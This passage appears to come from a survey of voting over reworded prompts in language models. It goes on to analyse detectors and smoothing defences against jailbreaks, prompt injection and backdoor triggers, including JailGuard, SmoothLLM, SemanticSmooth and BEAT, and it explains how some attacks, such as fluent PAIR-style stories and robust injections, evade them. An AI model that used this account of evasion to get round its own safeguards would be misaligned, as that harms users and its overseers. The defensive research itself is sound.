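Zhou and colleagues emphasise larger gains on hard problems, which the model had solved in at most half of its attempts at the original wording. On GSM8K, accuracy on these problems rose from 24.5% to 39.4%. But the researchers selected them because the model had done poorly with the original wording, so a change of wording was likely to help. The overall figures imply that accuracy on the remaining problems fell from almost 100% to about 97%.

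Liu measured a larger gain of 4.65 points from a vote of three when the small model Phi-4-mini judged whether a sentence answered a question, with the question reworded on every call. The model's answers were also set to be highly random, so the vote may have been correcting random errors as much as the effects of wording.

### Rewording without a vote

Faghih and colleagues also tried self-paraphrasing, a method that needs less computation, in which the model writes several rewordings of the question and then gives a single answer based on all of them. They report that this improved performance for six of the seven models they tested on SimpleQA. Those six did give a larger share of correct answers, but most of them also gave many more wrong answers. Results for four of the seven models show the range of outcomes.

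| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 97.2% → 77.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |

GPT-3.5 gave about nine extra wrong answers for each extra right one, so its accuracy when it did answer fell from 19% to 15%. It seems to have guessed more often, even though the prompt told it to say when it did not know. Only GPT-4.1 gave noticeably more right answers with almost no increase in wrong ones. GPT-4o was the only model whose share of correct answers fell. It answered less often, but its answers were right more often (49% compared with 45%).

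### Voting over different lines of reasoning

Voting became popular because of much larger gains from self-consistency, which resamples answers to one unchanged prompt. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models reason step by step and took the most common final answer from 40 solutions to each problem. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5%, for a single solution generated without randomness, to 74.4%.

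"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" hypothesizes that correct lines of reasoning agree on a final answer more often than incorrect ones. Different valid ways to solve a problem all lead to the same number, while different mistakes tend to produce different wrong numbers. Voting can therefore help even when a model is usually wrong. On AQuA, it raised PaLM's accuracy from 35.8% to 48.3%.

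Rewording a question does not necessarily lead a model to try a new method. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) compared sets of solutions to maths problems. The sets were the same size, but some covered more approaches than others. For all three models tested, majority voting worked better on the sets with more approaches. This suggests that asking a model to solve a problem by algebra and then by trial and error could be more useful than asking it twice in different words.

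The gains from self-consistency have shrunk as models have improved, because models mostly repeat the errors they still make. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) took a majority vote of five answers to each of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. The leading models gave the same answer all five times on 89–95% of questions, and usually did so even when they were wrong. Voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers and spoiled none. Small models gained more, 3.9 to 4.9 points, but voting also spoiled many of their correct answers. For one small model, it corrected 98 answers and spoiled 58.

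Voting can lower accuracy on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared single answers from small models with majority votes over 64 answers, and found that voting did worse on most of the hard science problems. Neither agreement among the first few answers nor a measure of the model's uncertainty over each word could identify the problems where voting would help.

### Voting across several models

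Different models also share many mistakes, so their votes are not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong, using one collection of 349 models and another of 71. Agreement was substantial, and higher among more accurate models.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Pooling models of unequal quality breaks another of the theorem's assumptions and lets weaker models outvote a better one.

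Models will inevitably make some of the same errors, because hard questions are hard for all of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) accounts for this by simulating nine models that make the same kinds of error at each level of difficulty, but independently of one another. Comparing the simulation with the real panel shows how much the remaining dependence reduces accuracy. The nine real models were equivalent to about two independent votes.

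### Ways of combining answers

A plain vote counts every answer equally. A weighted vote gives more influence to answers with higher scores, such as the model's confidence. If three answers are 12 with a confidence of 0.5 each and two are 15 with a confidence of 0.9 each, a plain vote returns 12, while a weighted vote returns 15 because its total confidence is 1.8, compared with 1.5 for 12.

Weighting the votes has rarely improved accuracy. Wang and colleagues weighted each of PaLM's solutions by its probability, adjusted for length, and got 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for a plain vote. The weights made little difference because PaLM assigned about the same probability to right and wrong solutions. Without the adjustment for length, which stops short solutions from dominating, accuracy was 59.9%. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested seven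 confidence-weighted methods with eight models on five question sets. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote. The weights almost never changed the winning answer, and when they did, the new answer was right 56.3% of the time.

A vote, like a disagreement score, depends on matching the answers correctly. Wang and colleagues used a program that read whatever followed "The answer is". A mistake in reading or matching answers can ruin the result. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2025) reports that a small model's score on multiple-choice questions about diagrams fell from 68.5% with a single answer to 3.1% with a vote over eight. Voting alone could hardly lower the score that much, so the program used to read the answers in this test was probably misreading them. This question set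 accounts for almost all of the apparent harm from voting across the paper's nine sets.

For free-form answers, another model can judge which ones match. *D-Mem* (2026) gives a model three answers and asks whether at least two mean the same thing, so "Jan 2023" matches "January 2023". The model must then copy one of the matching answers word for word, which prevents it from making up a fourth. *PoTRE* (2026) instead has a model read up to 16 long answers about finance and state the consensus.

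Such a judge can also choose an answer without counting votes. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) compared a judge's choice with a vote over groups of similar answers, rating the results from 1 to 10. With eight answers, the judge's choice scored 0.33 points above a single answer, while the vote's gain of 0.13 could have been chance. With 32 answers, the judge's advantage fell to 0.05, which could also have been chance. The judge may choose less well when it has more answers to compare.

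Kaya and colleagues avoid matching. They give the model eight altered copies of the image and question, average its probabilities for the next word across all eight, add the most likely word to a single shared answer, and repeat for each following word. On the five sets where both the original model and the vote produced usable short answers, this method averaged 65.7%. A vote over the same kind of altered copies averaged 64.7%, a vote over resampled answers 63.2%, and one answer 63.4%.

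### Checking the majority's answer

No way of choosing among the answers can help if none of them is right. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took majority votes over 16 solutions from three open models on 150 competition maths problems. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 solutions only 43% of the time.

They then collected eight further answers and replaced the majority's answer if enough of these agreed on a different one. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed anything. Having the model write and run programs worked better. When at least six of the eight programs had to agree, the programs corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and changed no right answers to wrong ones. Programs can fail in different ways from written reasoning, so their errors may be less correlated with the majority's.

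### The cost in calls

A vote over five rewordings takes five calls to answer the question and at least one more to write the rewordings. Checking that the rewordings keep the meaning, or that free-form answers match, adds to this. Five answers make 10 pairs to compare, and 30 answers make 435. In their test of added sentences, Wu and colleagues needed tens of millions of such judgements and used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to limit the computation.

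A vote over several answers does not have to take proportionally longer than a single answer, because the answers do not depend on one another and can be generated at the same time. In Kaya and colleagues' test, a vote over eight answers took 3.7 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for one.

A system can also stop as soon as one answer has three of the five votes, because the remaining votes cannot change the result. For a two-option question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time, this takes 3.3 calls on average instead of five.

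The money may still be better spent on a stronger model. Ma and Zhang combined 16 solutions from their weakest model with eight from a stronger one, and varied how many of the eight had to agree to overrule the weaker model's majority. At every threshold, the combination was less accurate than a plain vote over the stronger model's eight solutions.

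## Can disagreement reveal that a prompt has been manipulated?

Disagreement can reveal attacks that stop working when a few words or characters change. On its own, it is an unreliable sign of manipulation, because honest requests also get varied replies and some attacks still work after the changes.

Using disagreement to detect manipulated prompts relies on the hypothesis that an attack depends on its exact wording more than an honest request does. If someone misspells a word in a question about the capital of Peru, a model will still answer "Lima". But a jailbreak may only just get past the model's safety training, so a small change can make it fail. If a defender sends several altered copies of the jailbreak, the model may comply with some and refuse others.

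### How JailGuard scores disagreement

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; revised for a journal in 2025) turned this hypothesis into a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injection. It has 18 ways of altering an input, eight for text and ten for images. The text alterations range from adding punctuation marks to replacing words with synonyms or translating the whole prompt into another language and back. Two "targeted" versions make more changes in sentences containing the prompt's most frequent words, because long jailbreaks tend to be repetitive. The image alterations include rotating the image, blurring it and reducing the number of colours.

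The detector works in six steps:

1. It makes eight altered copies of the input.
2. The model replies to each copy.
3. A small language program turns each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, by averaging the vectors of its words.
4. The detector calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of replies, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and puts the results in a table with one row per reply.
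5. It divides each row by its total, so that the row adds up to 1, like a set of probabilities.
6. It calculates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between every two rows, and flags the input if any value reaches a threshold, which is 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images.

If *S_ik* is the similarity of replies *i* and *k*, the last two steps are

*Q_i*(*k*) = *S_ik* / Σ*_m* *S_im*

*D_ij* = Σ*_k* *Q_i*(*k*) ln(*Q_i*(*k*) / *Q_j*(*k*))

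Suppose there are only three replies. The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and the third has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them.

| | Similarities | Total | Row after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 1, 0.9, 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.476, 0.429, 0.095 |
| Reply 2 | 0.9, 1, 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.429, 0.476, 0.095 |
| Reply 3 | 0.2, 0.2, 1 | 1.4 | 0.143, 0.143, 0.714 |

The rows for replies 1 and 2 are nearly the same, so their divergence is small:

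0.476 ln(0.476/0.429) + 0.429 ln(0.429/0.476) + 0.095 ln(0.095/0.095) ≈ 0.005

The divergence between replies 1 and 3 is far larger:

0.476 ln(0.476/0.143) + 0.429 ln(0.429/0.143) + 0.095 ln(0.095/0.714) ≈ 0.85

This is more than 40 times the threshold, so JailGuard would flag the input. (KL divergence depends on direction, and from reply 3 to reply 1 it is 1.11.)

The threshold is strict enough that if seven of eight replies are identical, the eighth triggers a flag when its similarity to the others falls below about 0.75. The exact formula matters less, since average accuracy on a sample of 1,000 inputs fell only from 80.4% to 78.2% when Zhang and colleagues replaced KL divergence with a simpler measure of the distance between rows.

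JailGuard has a separate rule for attacks that fail on every copy. The eight refusals resemble one another and produce almost no divergence, so JailGuard also flags any input for which all eight replies contain a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry".

### What the original tests found

Zhang and colleagues collected about 11,000 inputs, of which 60% had not been manipulated and the rest were attacks of 15 types, 12 using text and three using images. The text attacks targeted GPT-3.5, and the image attacks targeted MiniGPT-4, an early open vision-language model. JailGuard classified 86.14% of the text inputs and 82.90% of the image inputs correctly. A detector that never flagged anything would have scored 60%. The best rival method for text scored 74.3%. It was a version of SmoothLLM, which combines a model's replies to altered copies of an input.

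The table shows how each text alteration performed alone. The last column follows from the published precision and recall figures.

| Alteration | Attacks flagged | Honest inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adding punctuation | 65.7% | 8.1% |
| Random insertion | 70.2% | 11.3% |
| Targeted insertion | 79.2% | 11.6% |
| Random deletion | 75.4% | 12.9% |
| Random replacement | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Targeted replacement | 84.2% | 19.5% |
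| Translation and back | 83.4% | 20.7% |
| Synonyms | 79.3% | 27.5% |
| Combination of three | 86.1% | 13.8% |

Synonym replacement and translation, the two alterations closest to paraphrasing, caused the most false alarms. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to slight changes in meaning. JailGuard's standard combination uses targeted insertion for about half the copies and splits the rest between punctuation and translation. For images, single alterations were 76.9% to 81.1% accurate. The standard combination flagged 88.3% of image attacks, but also about 21% of images that were not attacks.

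Comparing the replies to altered copies flagged 86.1% of text attacks, while searching replies to the same copies for refusal phrases flagged only about 42%. Many of the additional misses were prompt injections, because their hidden instructions usually contain nothing that would trigger a refusal.

However, the accuracy figures probably overstate how well the detector works, because Zhang and colleagues reported results on their whole dataset after using 70% of it to choose the thresholds and the combination of alterations. They advise users to retune the settings for their own system.

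They also kept only attacks that had succeeded, which for one jailbreak method left just two of 300 generated prompts. The choice is defensible, since a failed attack does no direct harm, but it means the results don't show how the detector handles failed attempts. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), another kind of detector caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output but only 81.5% of all attempts, with false alarms at 1%.

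Selecting successful attacks may also have biased the results towards the hypothesis. A jailbreak that works three times in ten can enter the collection because it happened to succeed when tried, and would then give mixed results even if nobody altered it. Every alteration in the main comparison changes the prompt, so the results do not separate sensitivity to wording from the model's ordinary randomness.

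As the number of copies rose from two to 32, the share of text attacks flagged grew from 66% to 100%, but for most alterations accuracy peaked at six to 14 copies and then fell. A single odd reply triggers a flag, so an honest request is more likely to be flagged with more copies. If each copy had a 2% chance of an odd reply, eight copies would trigger a false alarm 15% of the time and 32 copies 48% of the time.

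One unmanipulated question in the test asked whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole. Most replies put it at the South Pole in similar words. A few gave the same answer in different words, and the divergence reached 0.11, more than five times the threshold.

### Tests by other researchers

JailGuard did much worse on prompt injection when Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (*SALLIE*, 2026) later tested it with its original thresholds on a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

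| Input | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Text jailbreaks | 88% |
| Text prompt injections | 20% |
| Image jailbreaks | 39% |
| Image prompt injections | 56% |
| Honest text | 8% |
| Honest images | 13% |

Even the good result for text jailbreaks may have little to do with disagreement. The 313 prompts came from StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful questions. If Azov and colleagues used them without disguise, the model probably refused all eight copies of many prompts, which would trigger the separate rule for refusals.

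JailGuard missed between 71% and 93% of text injections, depending on the source of the text. This result is harder to dismiss, because hidden instructions in plain language can remain readable after a few random insertions, so the model may follow them on every copy. Some of the missed injections may have been harmless attempts that the model ignored on every copy, since Azov and colleagues do not describe removing failed attacks. They were also promoting a rival detector, and they retuned most of the other methods for their data but not JailGuard. JailGuard's low false-alarm rate suggests that a lower threshold would have caught more attacks but raised more false alarms.

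Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured AUROC, which avoids having to choose a threshold. They tested JailGuard against five kinds of jailbreak on three open models, then repeated the test with the same attacks but different honest inputs.

| Model | AUROC, honest inputs from SEED-Bench | AUROC, honest inputs from MM-Vet2 |
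|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| CogVLM | 0.74 | 0.60 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that unmanipulated inputs tended to produce more disagreement than attacks did. The drop probably occurred because SEED-Bench uses multiple-choice questions, while MM-Vet2 requires open-ended answers, which vary more. Azov and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their highest false-alarm rate, 20%, was on an earlier version of MM-Vet.

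Liang and colleagues were also presenting a competing detector, but that cannot explain a difference between two sets of honest inputs. Whether disagreement distinguishes attacks from honest inputs seems to depend at least as much on what honest users ask as on what attackers do.

### Why most alarms would be false

In JailGuard's original data, 40% of inputs were attacks. A public chatbot would presumably receive a far smaller share, so a higher proportion of flagged inputs would be false alarms.

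In tests on text, JailGuard flagged about 86% of attacks and 14% of honest inputs. If a detector had exactly those rates in everyday use, and one input in 1,000 were an attack, it would flag 86 of the 100 attacks in every 100,000 inputs. It would also flag 13,986 of the 99,900 honest inputs, so only 0.6% of the 14,072 flagged inputs would be attacks.

In general, if a share *π* of inputs are attacks, and the detector flags a share *t* of attacks and *f* of honest inputs, the share of flags that are attacks is

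*πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

The next table applies this formula to the assumed detector and to a more selective one. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of commercial and open detectors, reports that PIGuard, which specialises in detecting prompt injections, caught 92.1% of them and had a false alarm rate of 0.3%.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Flags that are attacks (86% and 14%) | Flags that are attacks (92.1% and 0.3%) |
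|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 41% | 97% |
| 1% | 6% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 24% |

The two detectors were tested on different data, so the table can't be used to rank them. It shows that the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate when attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 86% of attacks can flag only about one in 1,160 unmanipulated inputs if half its flags are to be correct.

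A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but disagreement scores may not separate manipulated prompts from ordinary ones well enough for this to work. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), apparently an earlier version of Liang and colleagues' paper, reports that detectors that use only a model's inputs and outputs, such as JailGuard, often caught no attacks under a strict limit on false alarms.

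Other approaches have false alarms too. In *BELLS-O*, every dedicated jailbreak detector tested flagged, on average, more than 25% of legitimate prompts that only looked like jailbreaks.

The false-alarm rate of a detector based on disagreement also depends on how much the model's answers vary without an attack. Faghih and colleagues found that even GPT-4.1 often changes its answers to difficult factual questions when they are reworded. Answers to requests for ideas vary more. Zhang and colleagues found that JailGuard regularly flagged harmless prompts, such as one asking for names for a friendly Telegram group, because the model suggests new names every time. An average false-alarm rate of 14% could therefore rise sharply on a service that people use for brainstorming.

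Some false alarms may still be useful as warnings that an answer is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues did not separate honest questions that the model got right from those it got wrong, so their results do not show how many false alarms do this. The system should check an answer that may be unreliable, but block the request if someone has tampered with the prompt. A system that blocked every flagged input would turn away about one honest request in seven.

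Flagged inputs could instead go to a slower, more accurate check. Under the assumptions above, they are about six times as likely to be attacks as inputs in general, so this would save work. But the first check is itself slow and expensive. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it takes one or two seconds and costs about one US cent per prompt if the model handles all eight copies at once. In the later tests, it took about 13 seconds for a typical input on Gemini and 15 to 21 seconds on the open models.

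### Triggers planted during training

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training can plant a backdoor. The model then behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, which might be a rare word, a phrase or a style of writing. Paraphrasing the input is one way to test for a trigger, because the rewording may remove it while keeping the meaning.

*ParaFuzz* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses disagreement to detect manipulated inputs to text classifiers, such as programs that label reviews as positive or negative. Suppose a trigger makes the classifier label a hostile film review as positive. If ChatGPT rewords the review and the trigger disappears, the label should return to negative. A review without a trigger should keep its label. ParaFuzz therefore flags any text whose label changes after rewording.

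Removing a trigger is difficult when the defender cannot identify it. When Yan and colleagues simply asked ChatGPT to paraphrase, it often replaced a few words with synonyms and left the trigger in place. In another case, it treated a nonsense phrase as part of a book review's meaning and included it in the new version.

They therefore borrowed fuzzing, a technique software testers use to find bugs by trying many variations of an input. The program starts with a few paraphrasing instructions and tests each one on clean texts and on texts with a stand-in trigger. If an instruction separates the two groups better than before or catches a text that earlier ones missed, the program keeps it and creates variations of it. The resulting instructions involve a strong change of style. For example, instructing ChatGPT to make the sentences sound like gossip removed a trigger based on biblical language.

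ParaFuzz achieved an average F1 score of 90.1%, compared with 80.3% for the best of three older methods. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of poisoned texts flagged. ParaFuzz did worse when the trigger was a sentence structure, catching 66% of the poisoned texts, but an older method that looks for out-of-place words caught only 5.5%.

These results are better than JailGuard's partly because a classifier has an easier task. It returns one of a few labels, and a change of style should not affect which label is right, whereas a chatbot's reply can change in many ways after a harmless rewording.

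In *Probe before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether paraphrasing could detect prompts containing triggers that switch off a chatbot's refusals. They used Google Translate to turn each prompt into another language and back, then scored it by how much the meaning of the chatbot's reply changed. The average AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.96 across four groups of tests. With false alarms limited to 5%, however, the method caught only 31% to 76% of triggered prompts on average, and none in some tests. For a trigger based on sentence structure, the AUROC fell to 0.66. Yi and colleagues point out that the method assumes paraphrasing will destroy the trigger, but some triggers survive it.

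In their own method, BEAT, the defender picks a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, adds the user's prompt to it, and samples ten replies. The model still refuses if the user's prompt is ordinary, but stops refusing if it contains the trigger. The AUROC averaged 0.996 and was 0.94 for the sentence-structure trigger.

BEAT probably does better because it compares the replies with a stable refusal, so it does not matter that a request for team names would get different names each time. But it would probably miss a hidden instruction that makes a model recommend a bad job applicant, because that instruction need not affect the model's refusals.

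Newer tests for triggers look for other kinds of inconsistency. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes Chain-of-Scrutiny, which has a model write out its reasoning and checks whether that reasoning supports the final answer. If a trigger determined the answer, the reasoning may not support it. This check does not depend on a paraphrase removing the trigger.

### Attacks that leave no disagreement

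A comparison of altered copies works best on attacks of middling strength. Suppose an attack has the same chance *q* of surviving each alteration, independently of the others. The chance that eight copies give mixed results is

1 − *q*⁸ − (1 − *q*)⁸

| Chance of surviving one alteration | Chance of mixed results from eight copies |
|---|---|
| 99% | 8% |
| 95% | 34% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 5% | 34% |

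Attacks in clear, ordinary prose, such as a persuasive story, are probably near the top of the table. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding punctuation was the least effective alteration against several kinds of long, story-like jailbreak, while translation caught about 90% of those that followed popular templates. Heavier rewording can disrupt such attacks, but it also disrupts more of the honest requests, as the false-alarm figures for translation and synonyms show.

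The most fragile attacks can escape detection as well, because JailGuard compares the replies to the altered copies with one another and not with the reply to the original prompt. If an injected instruction fails on all eight copies, the model answers the user's real question each time, the replies agree, and the detector lets the original prompt through with the instruction intact. The rule about refusals does not help, since the model hasn't refused anything. ParaFuzz avoids this gap by comparing the model's output for the reworded text with its output for the original.

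Other attacks produce consistent answers across rewordings because the model does not treat the request as harmful. One prompt that JailGuard missed was a request, on behalf of a story writer, for ways a character could carry valuables across a border without arousing suspicion. Zhang and colleagues describe such requests as close to the line between what the model will answer and what it will refuse. The model tends to answer them as it would any harmless question, even when they are reworded.

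## Can a vote over altered copies stop a manipulated prompt?

A vote over altered copies can stop an attack that depends on an exact string of characters, such as a machine-optimised suffix. It is much less effective against jailbreaks written in ordinary prose, because changing a few letters rarely affects them and a rewording that preserves the prompt's meaning usually preserves the attack.

JailGuard uses altered copies to decide whether to flag an input. The defences in this section use them to choose the reply, so they do not have to identify an attack first.

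### How SmoothLLM works

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomised smoothing from images to prompts. Their defence has four steps:

1. It makes *N* copies of the prompt and randomly alters a fixed share of the characters in each, for example 10%.
2. The model replies to every copy.
3. A judge labels each reply as a jailbreak or not.
4. If more than half of the replies are jailbreaks, the defence returns one of them. Otherwise, it returns one of the other replies, picked at random.

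A simple judge only searches for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it labels any helpful answer a jailbreak, even an answer to a harmless question. With a judge like that, the vote decides whether to answer or refuse, which is why the defence can return a reply labelled a jailbreak.

The defence can insert random characters, replace scattered characters, or replace a consecutive block. It applies these changes across the whole prompt because it has no information about where a suffix begins, or whether there is one.

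Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM mainly against GCG, a program that searches for suffixes. GCG broke Vicuna, an early open chatbot, in 98% of attempts, and Llama 2 in about half. With scattered replacements and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. With only two copies, the rates fell to 13.9% and 3.1%, because an attack then has to succeed on both to win a majority.

SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request in fluent prose until another complies. It halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

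### What the certificate covers

SmoothLLM comes with a formula for its chance of success. If each altered copy independently breaks the attack with probability *α*, the vote stops the attack with probability

Σ C(*N*, *t*) *α*^*t* (1 − *α*)^(*N* − *t*)

where *t* runs from *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*, and C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* of the *N* copies. A tie counts as a success for the defence. With ten copies, the formula gives these results:

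| Chance that one copy breaks the attack | Chance that the vote stops it |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | more than 0.999 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 |

As in the jury theorem, voting makes a fairly good defence nearly perfect and a poor one almost useless, because it amplifies whatever a single copy tends to do.

Robey and colleagues calculate *α* by assuming that the suffix is *k*-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least *k* of the suffix's characters change, and succeeds otherwise. Then *α* is the probability that the random alterations change at least *k* of those characters.

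The average attack prompt tested on Llama 2 was 168 characters long, including a 95-character suffix. Altering 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If changing eight suffix characters is enough to stop the attack, one altered copy stops it about 78% of the time, and a vote over ten copies stops it 99% of the time. If stopping it takes 12 changes, one copy succeeds about 9% of the time and the vote about 0.1%.

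The certificate therefore covers only suffix attacks that satisfy the assumption, and a defender cannot tell what *k* is for a new attack. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee for images is stronger in this respect, because it holds for every alteration below a certain size. SmoothLLM's certificate also guarantees only that the reply will not be a jailbreak, so a useless reply would satisfy it.

### A more realistic assumption

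Real attacks do not stop working at a fixed number of changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, altered GCG and PAIR prompts for Vicuna and Llama 2 and found that the success rate fell steeply at first and then levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013

where *k* is the number of changed characters. The last term means that about 1.3% of attacks still work however many characters change.

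They therefore call a suffix (*k*, *ε*)-unstable if, once at least *k* of its characters have changed, the attack succeeds with probability *ε* at most. The original assumption is the special case where *ε* is zero. The chance that one copy breaks the attack is then at least

*α* ≥ (1 − *ε*) × (probability that at least *k* suffix characters change)

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, a company accepts a 5% chance that an attack survives. The curve falls below 5% at six changes, so *k* is 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 24 altered characters, the probability of at least six changes in the suffix is about 98%, so *α* is at least 0.93. They say that ten copies are typically enough to stop 95% of attacks, but by their formula two would be enough.

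That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the 5% is an average over many attack prompts, while the formula should use the rate for the specific prompt under attack. If one suffix in 20 still worked after every alteration and the other 19 never did, the average would also be 5%, but voting would never stop that one suffix, however many copies the defender made.

Researchers also have to measure the curve separately for each attack and model. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off at a higher level, so the same settings give less protection against PAIR. A certificate based on existing attacks gives little assurance against a new kind.

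### Rewording instead of random typing errors

Random typing errors also make harmless prompts harder to understand. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, tried to avoid this with SemanticSmooth, which rewrites the prompt while aiming to keep its meaning. It has seven kinds of rewrite: correcting spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating into French, summarising, paraphrasing, and laying the prompt out under headings. The model under attack writes ten new versions and replies to each, and a vote decides whether to answer or refuse.

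A small network chooses which rewrites to use for each prompt by assigning a probability to each of the seven. It was trained on 50 GCG prompts, 50 PAIR prompts and 50 harmless instructions, and was rewarded when the model refused an attack or answered a harmless prompt correctly.

The table shows the original results for Vicuna. AutoDAN is an attack that improves a hand-written jailbreak by trial and selection. The last column is the share of harmless prompts for which the model followed a checkable instruction, such as writing entirely in lower case.

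| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM (scattered replacement) | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% |
| Spelling only | 14% | 52% | 50% | 42.9% |
| Verb tense only | 22% | 50% | 48% | 42.0% |
| Synonyms only | 10% | 48% | 44% | 37.8% |
| Translation only | 8% | 46% | 48% | 30.1% |
| Paraphrase only | 12% | 40% | 52% | 40.7% |
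| Headings only | 6% | 34% | 36% | 35.8% |
| Summary only | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% |
| SemanticSmooth (learned choice) | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% |

The learned choice did best against the two fluent attacks and lowered the score on harmless instructions by only 2.6 points. The drop was similar on GPT-3.5, at 2.1 points, but was 13.6 points on Llama 2. All three models date from 2023, and each attack covered only 50 harmful requests.

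The network tended to pick summaries and headings for attacks, and changes to spelling and verb tense for harmless prompts. It had partly learned to recognise attacks and alter them more heavily, so some of its success may come from having seen GCG and PAIR prompts in training. It had not seen AutoDAN prompts, and against those it beat a plain summary by only two points.

### Keeping the meaning or breaking the attack

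The single rewrites in the table show a trade-off between stopping attacks and preserving harmless instructions. Correcting the spelling barely changes a prompt, so it preserves harmless instructions well but leaves half of the PAIR attacks working. Summarising the prompt stops far more attacks, but the model loses more than a third of its ability to follow instructions.

One PAIR prompt asks for an explanation of mail fraud as part of a story set in a world where crime is legal and nobody can trace it. Correcting the spelling changes none of this. The summary helps because it leaves out part of the prompt. It keeps the story and the request but drops the claim that crime is legal, which may have been what led the model to comply.

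Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts, which end in a gibberish suffix. In 83 cases, the gibberish became a readable instruction, such as a request to write the answer as a poem or a piece of code. People shown the model's reply to an original GCG prompt and two possible paraphrases picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the suffixes seem to have some meaning for the model, and paraphrasing often preserves it. But the attack succeeded only 12% of the time after paraphrasing, which suggests that GCG depends mainly on the exact characters.

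Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, tried to get the benefits of both methods. Their defence damages random characters or words in each copy, which is meant to break the attack. A model then repairs the copy with one of SemanticSmooth's seven rewrites to make the prompt readable again. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, the newest of their four models. AutoDAN-Turbo is a later attack that combines several jailbreak strategies.

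| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN-Turbo success | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | 61.6% |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 31.3% |
| SemanticSmooth (learned choice) | 2.4% | 14% | 46% | 56.2% |
| Damage and repair (learned choice) | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 58.0% |

Damaging the prompt and then repairing it did slightly better than SemanticSmooth in every column, but more than a third of AutoDAN-Turbo attacks still succeeded. A repair based on the meaning of the whole prompt can restore a persuasive story along with the rest of the text.

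The word "guaranteed" in the title refers to a theorem that applies to any defence of this type. It states that the vote stops an attack with probability at least 1 − *ε* if

*α* ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/*ε*) / (2*N*))

For ten copies and a 95% success rate, the theorem's bound requires *α* to be at least 0.89. The exact binomial formula shows that 0.7 is enough, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight. More importantly, the theorem does not show that *α* is that high for any real attack, so the guarantee depends on an assumption, as SmoothLLM's does.

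### The 2026 audit

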